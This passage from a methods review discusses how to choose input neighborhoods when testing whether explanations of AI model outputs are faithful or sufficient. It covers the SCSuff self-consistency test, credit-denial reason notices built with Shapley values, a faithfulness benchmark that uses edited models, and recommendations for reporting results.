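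Depth corrects for part of this. Hitchcock and Woodward accept that a generalization can have exceptions and still explain. The broad explanation holds for every edit that the narrow one gets right, and for many others. But they acknowledge that accuracy and depth can conflict, and they don't say how much of one to give up for the other. Adding the limit avoids the conflict in this example, but nobody could list all the exceptions for a large language model.

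Ranges are also hard to compare when neither contains the other. One explanation might hold when the wording changes and another when the facts change, and counting edits won't help because a tester could write any number of either. Taken literally, depth favors a complete copy of the model, which is correct for every input but too complicated to help anyone. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall similarly objects that the account favors the most detailed explanations. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that moderately abstract explanations are best at identifying the changes that would have led to a different outcome. That is a sensible aim for explanations of models too, but the tester must still decide which changes are worth identifying.

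### Inputs that the model writes

A rationale at least makes clear which other inputs it covers, namely those that contain the same cited words. A self-explanation usually doesn't. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, therefore extend sufficiency to explanations of any form by considering all the inputs that could have the same explanation. Let e be the explanation of a model's output for the input x. The explanation is sufficient if

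p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x′) p(x′ | e)

for every answer y. The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to the original input. The right side is the average probability of that answer over the other inputs x′ that share the explanation, with each input weighted by how often it occurs among them. Those weights, p(x′ | e), are the neighborhood.

According to their theorem, an explanation can be sufficient under one input distribution and insufficient under another if the output varies among inputs that share the explanation. For example, suppose the toy classifier labels "a dreadful film" negative, and the explanation is that the text contains "dreadful".

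| Inputs that share the explanation | Average probability of "negative" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "a dreadful film" and "a dreadful book", equally often | 1 | sufficient |
| "a dreadful film" and "a dreadful film with a great cast", equally often | ½ | insufficient |

The classifier gives the original input the label "negative" with a probability of 1, so only the inputs in the top row match it. In general, a distribution that includes only inputs with the same output as the original makes the explanation sufficient, and adding inputs with a different output makes it insufficient. The verdict can't depend on the distribution if every input that shares the explanation has the same output. A robust explanation guarantees this within its region.

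The theorem is a strong reason to state the distribution, but only weak evidence that disagreement will occur in practice. Like the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, it shows that a conflicting neighborhood exists but does not show that a tester would ever choose it.

Nguyen and colleagues propose taking the distribution from the model, on the grounds that the inputs it writes capture its beliefs about what the explanation covers. Their test, SCSuff (short for self-consistent sufficiency), has four steps:

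1. The model answers the original input.
2. A separate prompt asks the model to explain the answer.
3. Another prompt gives the model the explanation and asks it to write alternative inputs.
4. The model answers each alternative, and the tester compares the distribution of these answers with that of the original answer.

The main advantage of SCSuff over a hint test is that the tester doesn't have to guess in advance what influenced the model. SCSuff also assesses the wording of an explanation, whereas some tests only compare the words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues report that SCSuff agrees with hint-style tests where both apply, and that changing the input distribution can change how sufficient an explanation is.

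They find that explanations are generally insufficient even in this setting, which they consider favorable to the model. The scores are only weakly related to a model's size, its accuracy or how varied its answers are. An earlier version, *Sufficiency is Relative*, described them as uncorrelated and concluded that scaling alone won't produce better explanations. Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models are better at changing their own answers, but finding one edit that changes an answer is a different skill from writing an explanation that determines it. Nguyen and colleagues could also predict from the model's internal activations which explanations would have the highest and lowest scores, so developers may be able to flag insufficient explanations without running the full test.

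One objection to letting a model set its own test is that it can pass with an explanation that gives no reason. If the explanation is "the answer is B because the evidence supports B", the model can pass by writing new questions whose answer is B. A model can also fail to generate the inputs that would expose its mistake. Suppose it explains a negative label by saying that the writer disliked the film. If it writes only plainly hostile reviews as alternatives, the test will omit favorable phrases such as "anything but a dreadful film", which could show that the explanation is wrong.

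A pass is therefore weak evidence. A failure is stronger evidence but not conclusive, because the model may have written alternatives that don't fit its explanation. If the explanation cites a blood pressure of 160 and the alternative describes a patient with a pressure of 120, a changed answer doesn't count against the explanation. Such errors are plausible because Mayne and colleagues found that models often wrongly predicted which edits would change their answers. A tester can reduce this problem by having someone else check that each alternative fits the explanation.

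Whether inputs chosen by the model should carry extra weight depends on how much the model knows about itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no access to the processes that produce their outputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a small advantage for a model's own explanations, even over those of stronger models, which suggests some self-knowledge but not enough to justify deferring much to its choice of inputs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency* objects that tests of this kind measure only self-consistency, and using the name "self-consistent sufficiency" largely concedes this. Passing on the model's inputs is best treated as a minimum requirement. An explanation that fails on suitable inputs the model chose doesn't determine the model's answer, and one that passes still needs testing on inputs from another source.

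### The purpose of the explanation

Shanklin and colleagues propose deriving the neighborhood from how people use an explanation, and they work through a case where the law regulates that use. An American lender that rejects an applicant has to send a notice stating the principal reasons, a duty that dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. It doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or to select the reasons by any particular method.

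Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed a procedure for writing these notices. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with the profile of someone the lender would approve. Shapley values then divide the difference between the two scores among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. The neighborhood consists of applications that combine some of the applicant's values with some from the approved profile. The lender has to choose the profile and decide how to treat factors whose effects depend on each other.

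Shanklin and colleagues argue that a profile close to the approval threshold suits this setting. The notice should explain why the lender rejected the applicant instead of approving them, and help the applicant see where they fell short. One of the two methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo researchers allow for such a profile, but their illustration uses a much more favorable one, set at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

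To see why the profile matters, suppose a risk score adds 0.05 for each percent of the credit limit in use and 1 for each late payment, and the lender rejects applicants who score above 2.6. An applicant who uses 60% of the limit and has two late payments scores 5.

| Approved profile | Profile's score | Share due to credit use | Share due to late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in use, no late payments | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
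| 50% in use, no late payments | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10% in use, two late payments | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Replacing the very favorable profile with one near the threshold changes the main reason from credit use to late payments. But the bottom profile, which is equally close to the threshold, makes credit use the only reason. Shanklin and colleagues' recommendation therefore narrows the choice but still allows more than one profile. Averaging over actual applicants near the threshold would give a single profile, but the reasons would then depend on who else had applied. The law allows even more choice, because the other method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with the average of all applicants.

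Interactions are harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency independently raises it by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
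| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either the credit history or the credit use would help this applicant more. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting them one at a time doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty of 4 applies when either factor is bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking gives both factors zero. Their Shapley shares are still 2 each, even though the applicant now needs different advice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and the purpose of the notice offer competing considerations here but no rule. They also leave open how to score the model's responses and how to combine the scores.

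The strongest objection to relying on purpose is that an explanation often has several purposes. Credit notices are also meant to discourage discrimination. To check for that, an auditor would compare applicants who differ in a protected characteristic, but this comparison doesn't help someone trying to qualify for a loan. Most other explanations have no purpose set by statute, and a person who asks a chatbot why it gave an answer may want to correct the answer, learn from it or decide whether to trust it. Shanklin and colleagues also cite the concern that ambiguity lets companies choose explanations that are difficult to contest, and a vaguely stated purpose would let them do the same.

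Even so, purpose is the best of the six starting points, because it can indicate when to use the others. Someone who relies on a model for routine cases has good reason to test on natural data, while a security team should test on whatever an attacker could submit.

### Testing the tests on edited models

A neighborhood could also be judged by whether it separates right explanations from wrong ones. This requires models for which the right explanation is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create such cases by changing what a model treats as true. One version treats the singer Rihanna as a researcher, and another treats her as a lawyer. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first version but not to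 the second.

A good faithfulness test should score a faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one. Zaman and Srivastava measure how often seven tests do this for two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. The tasks involve fact checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step reasoning. In a counting question, for instance, they make the model treat a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture, so that the number of fruits stays the same.

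Four of the tests edit the model's written reasoning and measure how much the probability of its answer changes. A large change counts as evidence that the reasoning is faithful for the first three edits in the table below, and as evidence that it is unfaithful for paraphrasing. The table gives the share of pairs that each test ranked correctly.

| Edit to the reasoning | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
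|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | 75% | 42% | 47% | 29% |
| Replace it with dots | 82% | 28% | 43% | 27% |
| Add mistakes | 49% | 41% | 58% | 42% |
| Paraphrase it | 56% | 56% | 61% | 58% |

The edit that worked best for Qwen on facts worked worst for Gemma on the same task. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that shortened reasoning may end in incomplete sentences unlike the model's training data, so the answer could change for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. They conclude that all seven tests often fail to beat a random baseline of 50%. Paraphrasing came closest to being reliable, scoring above 50% for both models on all four tasks, though the margin was statistically significant in only five of the eight cases. No test was significantly better than 50% on multi-step questions.

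Some of the lowest scores reflect the scoring more than the edits. The test that inserts random words ranked 0% of pairs correctly on every task. It gives only a pass or a fail, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. Zaman and Srivastava wrote most explanations in advance, so the explanations would rarely contain a randomly inserted word, and both explanations in a pair would usually get the same verdict. Even a test that passed or failed each explanation by tossing a coin would rank only 25% of pairs correctly, so 50% is the wrong baseline for tests of this kind. The scoring rule mattered just as much for the test that replaces the reasoning with dots. On Qwen's fact-checking questions, that test's result rose from 1% to 82% when Zaman and Srivastava measured the change in probability instead of recording only whether the answer changed.

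The benchmark also depends on whether the edits to the model worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring whether the model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It did so nearly always for facts but less than half the time for analogies, so the right explanation in the analogy task may not be known. In most experiments, they changed the model's knowledge by stating new facts in the prompt. Changing its weights instead lowered the scores but gave similar results overall.

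Nobody has yet used such a benchmark to compare the six proposals. A tester could do so by keeping the scoring rule fixed and changing only the source of the edited inputs. In the Rihanna example, asking "Is Rihanna a researcher?" should separate the two explanations, while inserting an adjective into the original question probably wouldn't. This kind of benchmark can rule out a neighborhood that fails to distinguish right explanations from wrong ones, but it can't show which of two successful neighborhoods is better, because they may suit different questions about the model.

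### Reporting a result

Since no proposal determines the neighborhood completely, a tester should report which neighborhood they used and why. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers a ten-item checklist for attributions, which includes stating the replacement values, the distribution of edits, the number of samples and random seeds, and the known ways the method can fail. For self-explanations, the tester should also report who or what wrote the edits, which ones they discarded, and how often each kind of edit occurred.

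Results for each kind of edit are more useful than a single average. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the model's answers to 95% of paraphrases, 80% of inputs with one changed fact and 50% of related questions. One user expects these three kinds of input in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%, and another expects 20%, 30% and 50%. The explanation will be right 90.5% of the time for the first user and 68% for the second. Users can calculate these figures from the separate results, but not from an average based on the tester's own proportions.

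Within each kind of edit, the tester should also report results by distance from the original input, such as the number of words or features changed. Random baselines help show whether a score is meaningful. Basu and Chakraborty's *ICE* compares each explanation with matched random ones under several kinds of edit and reports how often the explanation scores better, with a confidence interval.

The worst case needs its own figure, and it can mean the worst kind of edit or the worst single input. In the example above, the worst kind of edit is related questions, at 50%. The worst single input is one where the explanation is wrong, and such inputs exist for all three kinds of edit. Someone choosing where to use a model needs the figure for the worst kind of edit, while someone facing an attacker needs to know whether any single input makes the explanation wrong. If a search finds no such input,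 the tester should report how many inputs they checked and how they chose them, or prove that the explanation holds across the whole region.
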